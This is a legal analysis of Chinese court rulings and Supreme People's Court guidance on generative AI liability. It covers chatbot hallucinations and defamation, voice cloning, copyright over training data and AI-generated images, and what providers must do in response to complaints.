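On 29 June 2025, a man surnamed Liang, a relative of a university entrance exam candidate, asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a college. The chatbot, which a technology company ran on its own model, gave him inaccurate information about a campus. When he objected, it said again that the campus existed and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After Liang pasted in admissions information from the college's website, the chatbot said it had made a mistake and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999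 yuan, arguing that the answer had misled him, caused a missed chance to apply, and left him with the cost of checking the facts and pursuing the claim.

The court held that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company. Under Chinese law only people and organisations can make a binding declaration, so the chatbot could not make one or act as the company's agent or messenger. The company had not used the chatbot to communicate an offer of compensation, and had never agreed to be bound by its output. The court also thought a user could not reasonably rely on a randomly generated offer. The outcome might differ if a company set up a chatbot to quote prices or approve refunds, because it would then be using the model to express its own intentions.

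The court then classed the chatbot as a service, the term used in the Interim Measures, and gave four reasons for not applying product liability. The chatbot had no specific purpose and no workable quality standard to test it against. Information is not normally highly dangerous in itself. The provider could not adequately foresee or control what the model would write. Strict liability might also overburden providers and hold back the industry. The reason about testing is only partly convincing, because GB/T 45654-2025 sets pass marks for answers, though these mostly concern prohibited content and don't measure whether a general chatbot gets its facts right.

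That left the question of fault. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), the court said the duty of care should adjust as the technology develops, and it divided the duty into three parts:

- **Prohibited content:** the provider must review strictly for toxic, harmful and illegal material.
- **Warnings:** it must tell users prominently that answers may be wrong, and add a specific warning when a specialist question concerns someone's safety or property.
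- **Reliability:** it must use the technical measures common in the industry, so that the service is at least as reliable as the market average. Services for healthcare, counselling or emotional companionship must meet a higher standard.

An error about a campus is not prohibited content, so the case depended on the other two duties. The company had put notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in prominent places in the chat interface. It used several layers of safeguards and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. The court also counted the model's completed filing in the company's favour, and concluded that the company was not at fault.

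Liang also offered no evidence of any actual loss, and the court found that the false answer had not materially affected the decision about where to apply. He would therefore have lost even under strict liability, which still requires harm and causation. The court's choice of liability rule matters more for a future claimant who can prove a loss.

### The false conviction in Nanjing

The Nanjing case concerned much more damaging output. In September 2024 a lawyer, Li Xiaoliang, searched for his own name on the search engine Baidu. Its "AI smart answer" falsely stated that he had been sentenced to three years in prison, and showed a photograph of him in his lawyer's robe. Workers' Daily's *“AI幻觉”一本正经地胡编乱造，侵权责任谁担？* (2026) adds that, according to the answer, the sentence was for a bombing offence and the information came from search results.

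Li sent Baidu a lawyer's letter and complained repeatedly through its phone line and a Beijing government hotline, but the false story never fully disappeared. He sued for its removal, an apology at the top of Baidu's home page for eight months, 150,000 yuan for lost work, and damages for distress. According to Legal Daily's *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026), Baidu argued that hallucinations were unforeseeable accidents of an early technology and that the law should treat it as a neutral technology supplier.

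Both the trial and appeal courts rejected that defence. The Nanjing Intermediate People's Court reasoned on appeal that Baidu was a producer and publisher of content, with a higher duty to review what it published, because it had actively gathered and processed information and displayed the result to the public. MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) notes that the decision did not impose strict liability. Li won a written apology but no money, because the technology was at an early stage and Baidu had taken steps to fix the problem.

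| | Hangzhou | Nanjing |
|---|---|---|
| False output | Details of a college campus | A criminal conviction, with the man's photograph |
| Where it appeared | A private chat | Answers to public searches for his name |
| Interest at stake | Money and a missed opportunity | Reputation |
| Complaints beforehand | Corrections typed into the chat | A lawyer's letter and repeated complaints |
| Harm | None proved | Damage to his reputation |
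| Result | Claim dismissed | Written apology, no damages |

The kind of interest at stake probably mattered more to the different results than the label "producer" did. Reputation is a personality right, a type of right that protects a person's identity and dignity, and attaching a false conviction to a named lawyer plainly harms it. Liang had only an economic interest, so the court would not treat his alleged loss as unlawful unless the company had breached a duty of care. The label does not explain the difference, since the Hangzhou chatbot also looked up information and composed its own answer.

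A warning that answers may be wrong helps a user like Liang, who can check a college's website, but it does much less for a person the answer describes, who can't make other readers check. Li had also told Baidu about the error, so Baidu could hardly say it didn't foresee the same answer appearing again.

A case in which nobody had complained would be harder. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University who commented on the Hangzhou judgment for Song and Wu, reads the judgment's first duty as a duty of result, meaning that a provider is at fault if its service generates prohibited content, whatever precautions it took. Because Article 4 of the Interim Measures forbids infringing other people's reputations, a provider could, on this reading, be at fault from the first defamatory answer. The Supreme People's Court later took a more cautious approach.

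### Cloned voices and AI companions

Impersonation cases reached the courts earlier. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court decided the country's first case on an AI-generated voice, according to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026). The claimant, a voice actor surnamed Yin, had found works in Yin's voice circulating on well-known apps and traced them to a text-to-speech product.

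Five companies were involved, according to the Beijing Internet Court's *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025). A media company had hired Yin to make recordings and owned the copyright in them. It gave the audio to a software company, which built the synthetic voice from one recording and sold it on a third company's cloud platform. A fourth company obtained the voice through a fifth and offered it on its own platform.

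The court held that a person's rights in their voice extend to an AI version if the public, or the relevant audience, can recognise the person from its timbre, intonation and style. The judges compared the voices in court and found them highly consistent. Copyright in the recordings did not give the media company the right to authorise an AI clone. The court ordered the media company and the software company to pay damages. The other three defendants were not at fault and owed no damages, but the one that offered the voice on its own platform had to apologise, as did the software company. A developer that buys voice recordings therefore needs the speaker's consent as well as a copyright licence.

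In another case in the same collection, a celebrity surnamed He sued over a bookkeeping app that let users create AI companions. Many users had made companions with the celebrity's name and photographs. The operator sorted these characters by relationship, recommended them to other users, and built a system for "training" them with pictures and flirtatious lines. The court refused to treat the operator as a neutral technical service, because its design and algorithms had organised and encouraged the infringement. It ordered the operator to apologise and pay damages. The reasoning resembles that in the Nanjing case, in that a company has more responsibility for content it shapes.

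### Users who publish what a model writes

The Beijing Internet Court has also held a user liable for text that an AI service wrote. After a livestreaming host died, the user asked the service for a video script about the host's illness and death that would encourage people to look after their health, then told it to add material from online reports. The service searched several platforms and revised the script, and the user recorded and posted a video using the script without changing it. The video said that the host had relied on pills and alcohol, worked 15 hours a day, and faced pressure from the host's team to keep streaming against medical advice.

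The host's agency sued for 30,000 yuan. The user submitted a screen recording of the prompts and argued that the script had a basis in published reports. According to the Beijing Internet Court's *AI生成不是免责事由！* (2026), the court replied that a person who publishes AI output must verify it first. The user had cited no sources, had not checked whether they were reliable, and could not prove the main allegations. Hostile comments under the video showed that the agency's reputation had suffered. The court ordered an apology and some compensation. China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026), a July report that dates the ruling to March, adds that the user had failed to label the video as AI-generated.

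A court in Hangzhou's Binjiang district took a similar view of a blogger whose AI-written article falsely described an unrelated business as an important subsidiary of a well-known company. The blogger published for profit, knew the text might be wrong, and neither checked nor labelled it. Workers' Daily reports that he had to publish a correction and pay 30,000 yuan.

In cases like these, the publisher is easier to sue than the AI company. The claimant can see what the publisher posted and ask what they did to check it, without investigating the model. The AI company might also be liable for its part, but the claimant doesn't need to prove that to get a remedy.

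### The general rules in the SPC Opinions

The Supreme People's Court drew on both hallucination cases when it prepared the SPC Opinions. Article 3 applies fault liability to AI disputes unless a statute provides for presumed fault or strict liability. To judge fault, courts are to consider the setting, how autonomous and transparent the system is, how serious and widespread its risks are, what precautions developers and providers took, and what was technically possible. For users, courts are to consider how well they could foresee and control the harm. Under another article, courts are also to consider differences between general and specialised models, and between open and closed ones.

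The Opinions don't rank these factors, so two judges could weigh the same precautions differently. The law professor Fang Jianzhong considers the standard for finding fault hard to apply, even in a broadly favourable commentary, *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”* (2026).

Self-driving cars and other physical AI products come under product liability. Sun Haoliang writes in Legal Daily that generative AI is treated differently because it mainly produces information, whereas a self-driving car can injure someone directly.

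#### Notice and timely action

Article 7 applies when a model, without malicious prompting, generates content that infringes someone's reputation, privacy or other personality rights. The provider is liable for the harm if the person notifies it and it does not promptly take necessary measures, such as stopping the output. The notice must include preliminary evidence and the person's real identity.

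Zhou Jiahai, head of the Court's research office, gave the reasoning in CCTV News's *AI生成内容侵权，责任谁来担？最高法发文明确* (2026). Providers can't predict what every user will type or check so many answers beforehand, but they can act once someone reports a problem. The drafters borrowed this approach from the Civil Code, which requires internet platforms to remove users' infringing posts after notice.

The analogy is imperfect because a platform can respond to a complaint by deleting a post that someone else wrote, while an AI provider's own model composed the false statement and may produce it again in different words. Blocking the person's name is the simplest way to prevent that, but it may also remove accurate information. In September 2026 Li said that he had received Baidu's apology and that its AI now seemed to block his name, according to the headline of NetEase's *“AI智能回答”误称律师“获刑三年”被认定侵权* (2026).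 Such a block could make it harder for potential clients to find him.

Article 7 sets no deadline for "promptly" and doesn't specify whether a provider that ignores a notice must also pay for harm that occurred before the notice arrived.

The article also leaves open whether a provider can be liable before it receives a notice. According to People's Court Daily, the Court's adjudication committee wanted to keep the option of applying Article 1197 of the Civil Code to providers that ignore obvious infringements. Article 1197 makes a platform liable if it knew or should have known that a user was infringing someone's rights and did nothing. Li would probably have won under Article 7 because he complained repeatedly. A claimant who had not complained would do better under the Nanjing court's view of the provider as a publisher than under Article 7.

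#### Users who induce infringing output

A user who maliciously prompts a model into generating infringing content is liable for the harm. The provider is not immediately liable, but it can become liable too if it receives a notice and does not promptly stop the output or block the prompts concerned.

With limited exceptions, Article 4 prohibits using AI to create and publish a recognisable digital likeness of a person without their consent, or using recordings of their voice to build a recognisable clone. Close relatives can sue over unauthorised digital versions of the dead. Other articles cover unjustified price differences set by algorithms, fake celebrity endorsements, and the use of AI to uncover and expose private information. Consumers defrauded by a fake endorsement can claim punitive damages.

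#### Injunctions

Article 8 explains how courts should use the personality-rights injunction, an existing Civil Code remedy, when a judgment may come too late to help someone, such as a person whose face appears in a fake sexual video. The applicant needs evidence that delay would cause harm that is hard to repair. The court can order the user to stop, and platforms and AI providers to take measures to prevent further damage, as China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026) reports.

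Shen Weixing, a Tsinghua law professor, says in CCTV News's *人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026) that the measures must fit the circumstances and go no further than necessary. An order to block one video or prompt would usually meet that test, but an order to suspend a whole chatbot over one person's complaint probably would not.

#### Personal information in training data

Under Article 6, a developer generally does not infringe a person's rights by training a model on information that the person, or someone else acting lawfully, has already made public. The use must stay within a reasonable scope, and the person must not have expressly refused. If the training would significantly affect the person's rights, the developer needs consent as the law requires.

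To decide what is reasonable, courts consider whether the model needs the information, how sensitive it is, and what uses the person could have expected when it became public. A professional biography on a company website would probably pass this test more easily than a post about an illness in a patients' forum, even if anyone could read both. The article lets people object but has no provision for telling them that a developer has used their information. It also does not override the voice rule in Article 4, so the fact that a recording is public does not by itself allow a developer to clone the voice.

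#### Open-source developers

The Opinions allow courts to excuse a developer that supplies code modules free of charge under an open-source arrangement and publicly explains their functions and safety risks. Shen explains that such developers can't control what others later do with their work. The wording refers to code, so it is unclear whether it also covers published model weights. If it does, developers of open-weight models would have a strong reason to document the models' risks when releasing them. Fang says the limits of liability for open and closed models still need clearer rules.

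### Whether strict liability would burden a young industry

According to Zhao, the Supreme People's Court said it chose fault liability to avoid excessive liability while the technology and industry are at an early stage. The Court's president, Zhang Jun, had made a similar point to the legislature in March 2026, saying that courts had correctly judged the "margin for error" in innovation (Dang, 2026, *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care*). Xiao Wan, a judge at the Hangzhou Internet Court, fears that strict liability would have a chilling effect and prefers to let standards of care develop case by case.

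The argument against strict liability has some merit. A chatbot answers questions on almost any subject, and current methods can't eliminate false answers. Even a provider that had tested its model well and warned its users would have to pay when an error caused loss. A large company could treat these payments as a cost of business, but a small developer might avoid useful subjects such as medicine or law.

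The argument is weaker for the largest companies. Xinhua puts China's AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, and Baidu is a large, established company. Claimants would still have to prove harm and causation under strict liability, so providers would not be liable for every mistake. The additional cost would come from compensating people who suffered a proven loss even though the provider took reasonable precautions. The fault rule leaves that loss with the victim, who usually has less money than the provider and cannot improve the model.

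The main objection is that victims can't see the information they may need to prove negligence, such as what data the company used, which safeguards it switched off, or how many similar complaints it had received. The Hangzhou court's test of industry practice makes this harder, because an outsider may not know which measures competitors use. If the whole industry is careless, a company that matches the average may also escape liability.

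Under the Opinions, if a party holds documents or electronic data and refuses to produce them without good reason, the court may accept the other side's account of what the material would show, according to Beijing News's *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (2026). Courts must also guide the parties in presenting evidence and use technical experts where necessary. In copyright cases, a developer that denies infringement must produce evidence about its training data and process.

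In an earlier Beijing case, a platform hid a user's short post and suspended the account for a day because its software judged the text to be unlabelled AI writing. The user denied using AI. The Beijing Internet Court put the burden of explanation on the platform, which controlled both the software and the decision. The platform produced its algorithm filing, but the court could not tell how the filing related to the dispute and ordered the platform to restore the post. Because this was a contract claim, the ruling does not change the burden of proof in negligence cases, but its reasoning could help a claimant who faces a company's unexplained technical defence.

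Notice also helps claimants with evidence, because a person who complains and keeps a copy can prove what the provider knew and when, without access to the model. This works well for someone like Li, who saw the false answer about him every time he searched, but badly for victims who never see the output, such as a job applicant rejected because a chatbot gave the employer a false answer in private.

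Notice is also of little use when a single answer causes serious injury. Article 7 covers infringements of other people's personality rights that can be stopped, but a complaint comes too late once someone has followed dangerous medical advice. Sun's distinction between cars and information is less convincing here, because false information can lead to physical injury when someone acts on it. The account by King & Wood Mallesons lawyers, published by CTILS, leaves open what safeguards courts would require if a hallucination led to mental harm or death, especially for minors and other vulnerable users.

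The cases so far suggest that courts may be giving too much weight to the argument that the industry is young. In Nanjing, the technology's early stage counted in Baidu's favour even after the court had found the company at fault. A provider that expects only to apologise has little financial reason to prevent the next false claim of a conviction, although publicity and legal costs may give it some. Awarding damages after finding fault would not have required strict liability or penalised companies that had taken proper care.

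Presumed fault would answer the objection about evidence more directly. A careful provider could avoid liability by showing its tests, safeguards and complaint records, which it needs to keep anyway, and the victim would not have to piece them together from outside. But the Civil Code allows presumed fault only where a statute provides for it, so the legislature would have to make the change, and the Supreme People's Court could not make it through a policy document.

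## Answering copyright and competition claims over training and output

A company whose cartoon character appears in AI-generated pictures can sue for copyright infringement over the pictures themselves or over the copying of its work to train the model. The leading Chinese judgments against AI platforms concern the pictures. The courts agree that a platform can be liable for such pictures but disagree about when.

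### Three image platforms

The company that holds licensed rights to Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, brought the first two cases. In Guangzhou it sued the operator of a website that offered a chatbot and an image generator. The site produced pictures resembling the character in response to requests such as "generate an Ultraman Dyna". According to Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement* (2024), the operator used another company's model through an API.

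The Guangzhou Internet Court ruled on 8 February 2024, just over a month after the licensee filed the case. It found that the operator had directly infringed copyright by reproducing and adapting the protected images. The court ordered the operator to block similar pictures with measures such as keyword filters. It did not order the removal of Ultraman images from the training data, because the operator had not trained the model and the licensee had not sued the model's supplier.

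The licensee asked for 300,000 yuan, and the court awarded 10,000, including expenses. In setting damages, the court considered whether the operator had met its duty of care, which it drew from the Interim Measures. That duty required the operator to provide a complaints channel, warn users not to infringe others' rights, and label AI output prominently. The operator had fallen short, but it had tried to limit further infringement and the pictures had not spread far.

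The Hangzhou case concerned a platform where users could train LoRA models, small add-ons that steer a large image model towards a particular character or style. Users uploaded pictures of Ultraman, chose a base model, adjusted its settings and published the resulting add-ons for others to use. The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled on 25 September 2024, and the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court decided the appeal on 30 December (Ma, Xu and Wu, *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, 2026).

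The court did not hold the platform directly liable, because its users had chosen what to generate and whom to show it to. The court also accepted that a platform cannot check everything its users upload or create. But it found contributory infringement, meaning the platform was at fault for letting its users infringe. *China GenAI Litigation Update* (Ran, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists the factors the court weighed, which were the type of service, the fame of the work and how obvious the infringement was, how widely the infringement could spread, how the platform made money, and what it had done to prevent infringement. The platform had to delete the published pictures and add-ons, take steps against new ones and pay 30,000 yuan.

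The third case had similar facts but the opposite result. A user of another platform trained and published a LoRA model of Medusa, a character in the Chinese animated series *Fights Break Sphere*. On 3 November 2025, the Jinshan District People's Court in Shanghai found the user liable for direct infringement and cleared the platform.

| | Guangzhou | Hangzhou | Shanghai Jinshan |
|---|---|---|---|
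| Where the character came from | The model behind the website | Pictures uploaded by users | Pictures uploaded by a user |
| Platform's liability | Direct infringement | Contributory infringement | None |
| Result for the platform | Filter output, pay 10,000 yuan | Delete pictures and add-ons, prevent new ones, pay 30,000 yuan | No liability |
| Precautions the court looked for | Complaints channel, warnings, labels | Reasonable steps to prevent infringement, given the work's fame and the platform's profit | Complaints channel, copyright terms in the user agreement |

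### Control, knowledge and profit

Who supplied the character seems to have mattered more than who controlled the model. In Guangzhou, the user typed a name and the service provided the rest, whereas in the other two cases users uploaded the pictures. Control over the model does not explain these results, because the Guangzhou operator merely passed prompts to another company's model, yet it was the only platform that a court treated as a direct infringer.

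Lawyers disagree about how far the courts share an approach. Ma and colleagues see a consensus that platforms are not direct infringers when users supply the material and the prompts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property 2026*, add three exceptions, for platforms that provide infringing training data, directly control what the model generates, or collude with users. The Guangzhou operator does not clearly fit any of them. Ran and colleagues describe two approaches, with Guangzhou's close to strict liability. Their account fits the judgments better. The courts differ less on damages, because both found fault before awarding them. The Guangzhou court ignored fault only when it found infringement and ordered the operator to stop.

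The Hangzhou and Jinshan courts most likely reached different results because of what each platform could be expected to know. The Hangzhou courts decided that the platform should have known what its users were doing, and Ultraman's fame made that easier to conclude. A search of published add-ons for "Ultraman" would turn up mostly the protected character, while a search for "Medusa" would also turn up the monster of Greek myth, whom anyone may draw. It is unclear whether the Jinshan judges reasoned this way, because their court had not published its judgment when Li and colleagues wrote. By Li and colleagues' account, the platform avoided liability because it had a complaints channel and copyright terms in its user agreement, and because evidence of fault was lacking.

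A platform would be unwise to rely on that, because the Hangzhou ruling was upheld on appeal and requires active prevention as well as a way to complain. The ruling also sets a higher standard for platforms that profit from the service. But the finding of infringement in Guangzhou did not depend on profit, and the role of profit in Jinshan is unknown.

Article 12 of the SPC Opinions now directs courts to consider the type of service, the source of the training data, each party's role in producing the content, the precautions taken and the profit made. Beijing Youth Daily's *最高法发布重要《意见》* (2026) reports that Li Jian, who heads the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property division, said a company cannot escape liability just because AI generated the content. Liability should match a party's control and duty of care. This is closer to Hangzhou's approach than to Guangzhou's, and a website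 that only rents a model could use it to argue for lighter treatment.

Users have fewer defenses. A user who knows or should know of an earlier work and uses AI to make something substantially similar infringes copyright, unless an exception such as fair use applies.

### Producing training records in court

Article 12 also divides the burden of proof. The copyright owner must show that the model generated the disputed content and that it is substantially similar to the protected work. A developer that denies infringement must produce evidence of where its training data came from, how it trained the model and how the model works, with supporting scientific theory if needed.

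Zhao says a developer "may be required" to do this. Under the firmer Chinese wording in Yicai's *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (2026), the court should order it. Xiao Youdan, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told Yicai that this was the most groundbreaking part of the copyright provisions because it lets courts see inside the "black box".

Training records could help a developer defend itself, as well as expose it to liability. Copyright does not stop two people from independently creating similar pictures, so a developer could use its records to try to show that its model was not trained on the work. The Guangzhou court thought the defendant had probably had access to Ultraman because the character is so well known. A company that rents its model has no training records to rebut such a finding, so it would need a contract that requires the supplier to provide them.

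The rule does little for an author who only suspects that a developer trained on their novel, because the author must first find output that resembles the book. Even then, the developer may not have to disclose its complete training dataset. Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) notes that China has no mature, uniform procedure for such disclosure in litigation. Judges rely on orders to preserve evidence, the burden of proof and their own power to collect evidence.

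### What the Hangzhou ruling said about training

The Hangzhou Internet Court also commented on training, and lawyers interpret its comments differently. According to Zhong Lun's *人工智能3.0*, the court favoured leniency during training, when a model learns from the ideas, language and style of existing works, and strictness once output reaches the public. On this reading, training could be fair use if it was not meant to reproduce the original expression and did not interfere with normal use of the work or unreasonably harm the owner. Ma and colleagues go further, saying that the court recognised training as fair use and therefore refused to order the deletion of data related to Ultraman.

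Ran and colleagues read the ruling much more narrowly. Nobody had produced evidence that the platform trained its own base model on Ultraman pictures, because users had uploaded the pictures and done the training. In their view, the court mentioned fair use only to explain why the platform need not delete every Ultraman image it stored. Users might keep some for private study or enjoyment, and the rights holder or its licensees might have uploaded others.

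The narrower reading is safer for a developer. The court's remarks suggest it is sympathetic to training, but it did not have to decide whether a company may copy protected works to train its own model. Zhong Lun also acknowledges that, because users supplied the data, the case left important questions open, including whether problems with the data itself would rule out fair use.

### Why the Supreme People's Court left training open

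The SPC Opinions do not settle the matter. Some of their drafters published a commentary the same day that, according to Yicai's summary, sets out two positions. Supporters of free use compare training to human learning, and say it usually neither reproduces a work nor interferes with its normal use. They add that a developer could not realistically negotiate with the owners of millions of works. Opponents reply that models sometimes do reproduce their training data, or generate content that competes with it. They also think that commercial and non-commercial training may deserve different treatment, and that training does not fit within the existing fair use rules.

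That last objection is hard for a court to overcome. Chinese copyright law lists the permitted uses, and commercial model training is not among them. The list ends with other circumstances "provided by laws and administrative regulations", but a policy document from the Supreme People's Court is neither a law nor an administrative regulation. The Court amended its formal interpretation on copyright disputes, effective 1 September 2026, and LexisNexis' *SPC Amends Judicial Interpretation on Copyright Civil Disputes* (2026) says the changes refined how courts apply fair use. Six days later, the Court still described the status of unlicensed training as disputed.

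Some scholars try to avoid relying on the fair use list. One theory is that a language model breaks works into fragments for statistical analysis and never uses their expression, so copyright does not apply. Another is that loading works briefly into memory is not legally copying. Ran and colleagues point out that the second theory fails if a developer downloads works and stores them permanently, as most developers probably do. Ye, Zhao and Lu (2026), of the law firm Han Kun, warn that loading, analysing and storing works on a server for training may very well infringe the right of reproduction.

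Developers therefore take some legal risk when they train models, and the Interim Measures separately require them to respect intellectual property. The risk has been modest in practice, because copyright owners have to discover the copying and courts have been reluctant to punish it. But it would grow quickly if a court ruled against a major developer, since a company cannot easily remove a work from a trained model.

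Other state bodies are working on the same questions. In September 2026 the National Copyright Administration issued a five-year plan, which Sina's *AI版权规则要来了！* (2026) presented as a sign that AI copyright rules were coming. On 26 November the National Data Administration published draft guidance on data rules for AI. According to the headline of Sina's *国家数据局* (2026), the guidance says AI companies must not infringe others' copyright, trade secrets or privacy. This leaves open the harder question of whether unlicensed training is an infringement.

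### Whether AI output can have copyright

The Court also left open whether a picture or text made with AI can have copyright. The drafters started from three conditions in the Copyright Law: a human must have created the work, it must be original, and it must take some form of expression. They found wide disagreement over whether AI output can meet these conditions, and added that no country had yet legislated on this. English law is arguably an exception. Ran and colleagues explain that it treats the person who makes the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author.

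Chinese trial courts have become stricter since the Beijing Internet Court first recognised copyright in an AI-generated image. In September 2025 the same court rejected a claim because the claimant could not produce complete records of how the image was made. Two months later a court in Shanghai's Huangpu district treated a loosely organised list of prompts as mere ideas, which copyright does not protect. Li and colleagues conclude that users now need to keep their prompts and drafts, and may have trouble if they cannot reproduce the result. Reproducing an image is difficult because the same prompt often produces a different picture.

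The Opinions are more definite about patents. A person who uses AI to make an invention counts as its inventor if they contributed creatively to its essential features.

Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The Evolving Relationship* (2026) attributes both gaps to a lack of consensus inside the Court. The drafters consulted lower courts, government departments, industry and selected scholars, but not the general public. Until the Court fills these gaps, a company that sells AI-made characters or illustrations cannot be sure it can stop a competitor from copying them.

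### Fake posts and copied models

Competition law can apply where copyright is uncertain. In a case reported in May 2026, the operator of a well-known social media platform sued two companies over a writing tool that produced product recommendations and travel guides in the platform's style. The platform's rules require users to share real experiences. The tool could invent an experience from a product's name and features, and it encouraged users to post the result.

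The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court treated the platform's body of genuine posts as a legally protected competitive interest. It found that the companies had breached their duty of care in both how they ran the tool and what it was for, and ordered them to pay 100,000 yuan, according to eHangzhou's *China's first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case*.

A general chatbot can also write fake reviews, but the two companies had built and advertised features specifically for this platform, under names associated with it. After this ruling, developers have more reason to worry about what they promote than about everything their models could write. In the Beijing AI companion case, the operator's design choices also counted against it. Li Jian has since said that courts should treat AI-generated fake traffic, fake praise and misleading promotional videos as unfair competition.

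Developers can also use competition law to protect their own models. Zhong Lun describes one dispute as China's first over the unauthorised use of another company's model structure and parameters. The operator of the video app Douyin, which had a filter that turned people into comic-book characters, sued the company behind a rival photo app, B612, over a similar filter. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court held that copying the model was unfair competition. Under competition law, a court does not have to decide whether a model's parameters are a copyright work. A developer accused of copying would also benefit from having records of its own training.

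The SPC Opinions similarly tell courts to protect data that a developer has lawfully collected, created, bought or licensed. People's Daily Online's *“说法”特别策划* (2026) describes a company that spent almost three years building a collection of voice recordings, then found part of it on another company's website, where registered users could download it. *China’s supreme court drafts guidelines to tackle AI disputes* (Cao, 2026) reports that courts concluded 908 cases over data ownership and transactions in 2025, up 25.6 percent from the year before. Developers thus have fairly clear protection for the datasets they assemble, but the rights of authors whose works went into those datasets remain unclear.

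### What developers must change, and what it costs them

These precautions are not technically demanding. A company that offers an image generator needs a complaints channel, copyright terms in its user agreement, and filters for the names of famous characters. If it hosts models trained by users, it should also check the published models for obvious infringement and remove those that infringe. Name filters are easy to evade, since a user can describe Ultraman without naming him or upload a picture of him. But the courts require only reasonable measures, so a platform can meet that standard even if some infringing pictures get through.

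Training records take more work, because a developer cannot easily reconstruct them years later. The security standard already calls for records of data sources and permissions, but a developer should also record which version of a model it trained on each dataset. The Opinions give developers a reason to keep these records even if they do not expect an inspection.

The awards are very small compared with the cost of training a model. The two Ultraman awards total about $5,900 at the exchange rate in eHangzhou's report. DeepSeek put the computing cost of the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, at about $5.6 million, roughly 950 times as much. That cost was low for the time, and it excluded research, staff and earlier experiments.

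The comparison needs care because none of the defendants in the three image cases was a leading model developer, and each case concerned one character or series. If 1,000 rights holders each won 30,000 yuan, the total would be about $4.4 million, close to the cost of that training run. But each would have to find infringing output, collect evidence and sue, and the award might not cover the lawyer's fees.

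Orders to change a service could cost a developer much more than damages. Blocking a character's name takes little work, but removing a work's influence from a finished model might mean retraining it. The Guangzhou and Hangzhou courts both turned down requests to delete training material, and neither defendant had trained its own base model on the disputed pictures. How a court would treat a developer that had done so is the open question with the most money at stake.

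## How filings, standards and judgments bear on one another

Suppose a chatbot on the CAC's list of filed services falsely tells people who ask about Gao, an accountant, that a court convicted her of embezzlement. Gao complains, and the company blocks one phrasing of the question, but other phrasings still produce the accusation. She can now turn to the company, the CAC and a court, and the records she needs at each stage come largely from duties that apply at another stage.

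### From a false answer to formal notice

Gao has to show that somebody else saw the accusation, because reputation depends on what other people think. Cheng Xiao (2026) argues in *论生成式人工智能侵害名誉权的侵权责任* that an answer shown only to the person it describes is normally not published. One other reader is enough, but Gao can't meet this requirement by sharing the answer herself. She would do better to ask a client who saw it to save the whole conversation, including the prompt. The prompt matters because an accusation is a factual claim when it answers a question about her record, but not when it appears in a crime story the user requested.

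Gao can notify the provider under Article 7 of the SPC Opinions through the complaint channel that the Interim Measures require. The notice must include preliminary evidence and her real identity. Tapping a "report" button probably provides neither, so she should send screenshots, dates, prompts and proof of who she is.

The same complaint also obliges the provider, under the Interim Measures, to correct and report illegal output. A company that ignores Gao therefore risks a penalty as well as a lawsuit, and its complaint log records when it learned of the problem.

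Inaction also makes the company's fault more serious. Xu Wei (2025), in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, regards the original false answer as negligent at most, but thinks that doing nothing after proper notice may amount to intent, which would strengthen a claim for distress. Xu would normally have Gao pay for her first notice, and the company pay for later ones if it had failed to respond.

Blocking one phrasing may not be enough, although Xu does not expect a provider to guarantee that the accusation will never return. For copyright cases, Xiong Qi (2025) proposes in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任* that a platform should have to change a model's parameters only when a particular prompt reliably reproduces the infringing content. Under the same test, Gao could ask for more than a keyword filter if the same question about her produced the same conviction every time.

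Cheng rejects the notice approach altogether. He argues that the output is the provider's own act, so the provider cannot wait for complaints as a platform does with users' posts. The Supreme People's Court adopted a notice rule six months later. The disagreement hardly affects Gao's claim over the answers given after she complained, but it could determine whether she recovers anything for the earlier ones.

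### What the filing record can prove

The company would probably defend itself with its filing number, its security assessment and the test results behind that assessment. The Hangzhou court counted a completed filing in the provider's favour but did not examine how well the model had performed in its tests, and no published judgment appears to have done so.

A dispute over speech recordings suggests how much weight a filing might carry, although it involved a different kind of registration. *科技法治典型案例集*, a collection compiled by a Beijing Party office, reports that the owner of the recordings had a data registration certificate. The courts accepted the certificate as preliminary evidence that the owner held the data and had collected it lawfully, but the other side could still disprove this. According to the commentary on the case, giving the certificate more weight would have given an administrative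 registration too much force while the law on data ownership was still immature.

A model filing probably deserves similar treatment. It is good evidence that the company tested a model before launch, but weaker evidence that it tested the version that accused Gao, since developers update their models often. It is also weak evidence of whether a model makes up criminal convictions, because a model can fail every test question on defamation and still pass overall.

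Filing may matter more to the degree of fault. Xu reasons that most infringing output results from negligence rather than intent, because providers must complete a security assessment and filing before they open a service to the public. On that view, a filing could reduce what the company owes Gao even if it did not defeat her claim.

The record can also hurt the company. Its assessment might show that the model often invented criminal records, or that nobody repeated the tests after an important update. Gao probably couldn't get these documents from the CAC, but she could ask the court to order the company to produce them, and the court could hold an unjustified refusal against the company.

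### Whether compliance protects a provider

Compliance helps a provider's case but does not rule out liability. Cheng proposes a two-step test. The court first asks whether the provider breached a legal duty meant to keep output accurate or prevent harmful content. If it did not, the court asks whether the provider could have prevented the false statement with the technology available at the time. A company that has met every administrative requirement can still lose at the second step.

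If the chatbot searched the web before it accused Gao and cited a news report that does not exist, Cheng would find negligence, because the provider failed to check that the chatbot's source was real. If the link led to a real but mistaken report, he would generally find that the provider had taken enough care, since it cannot verify every page on the internet. The filing would not change either result.

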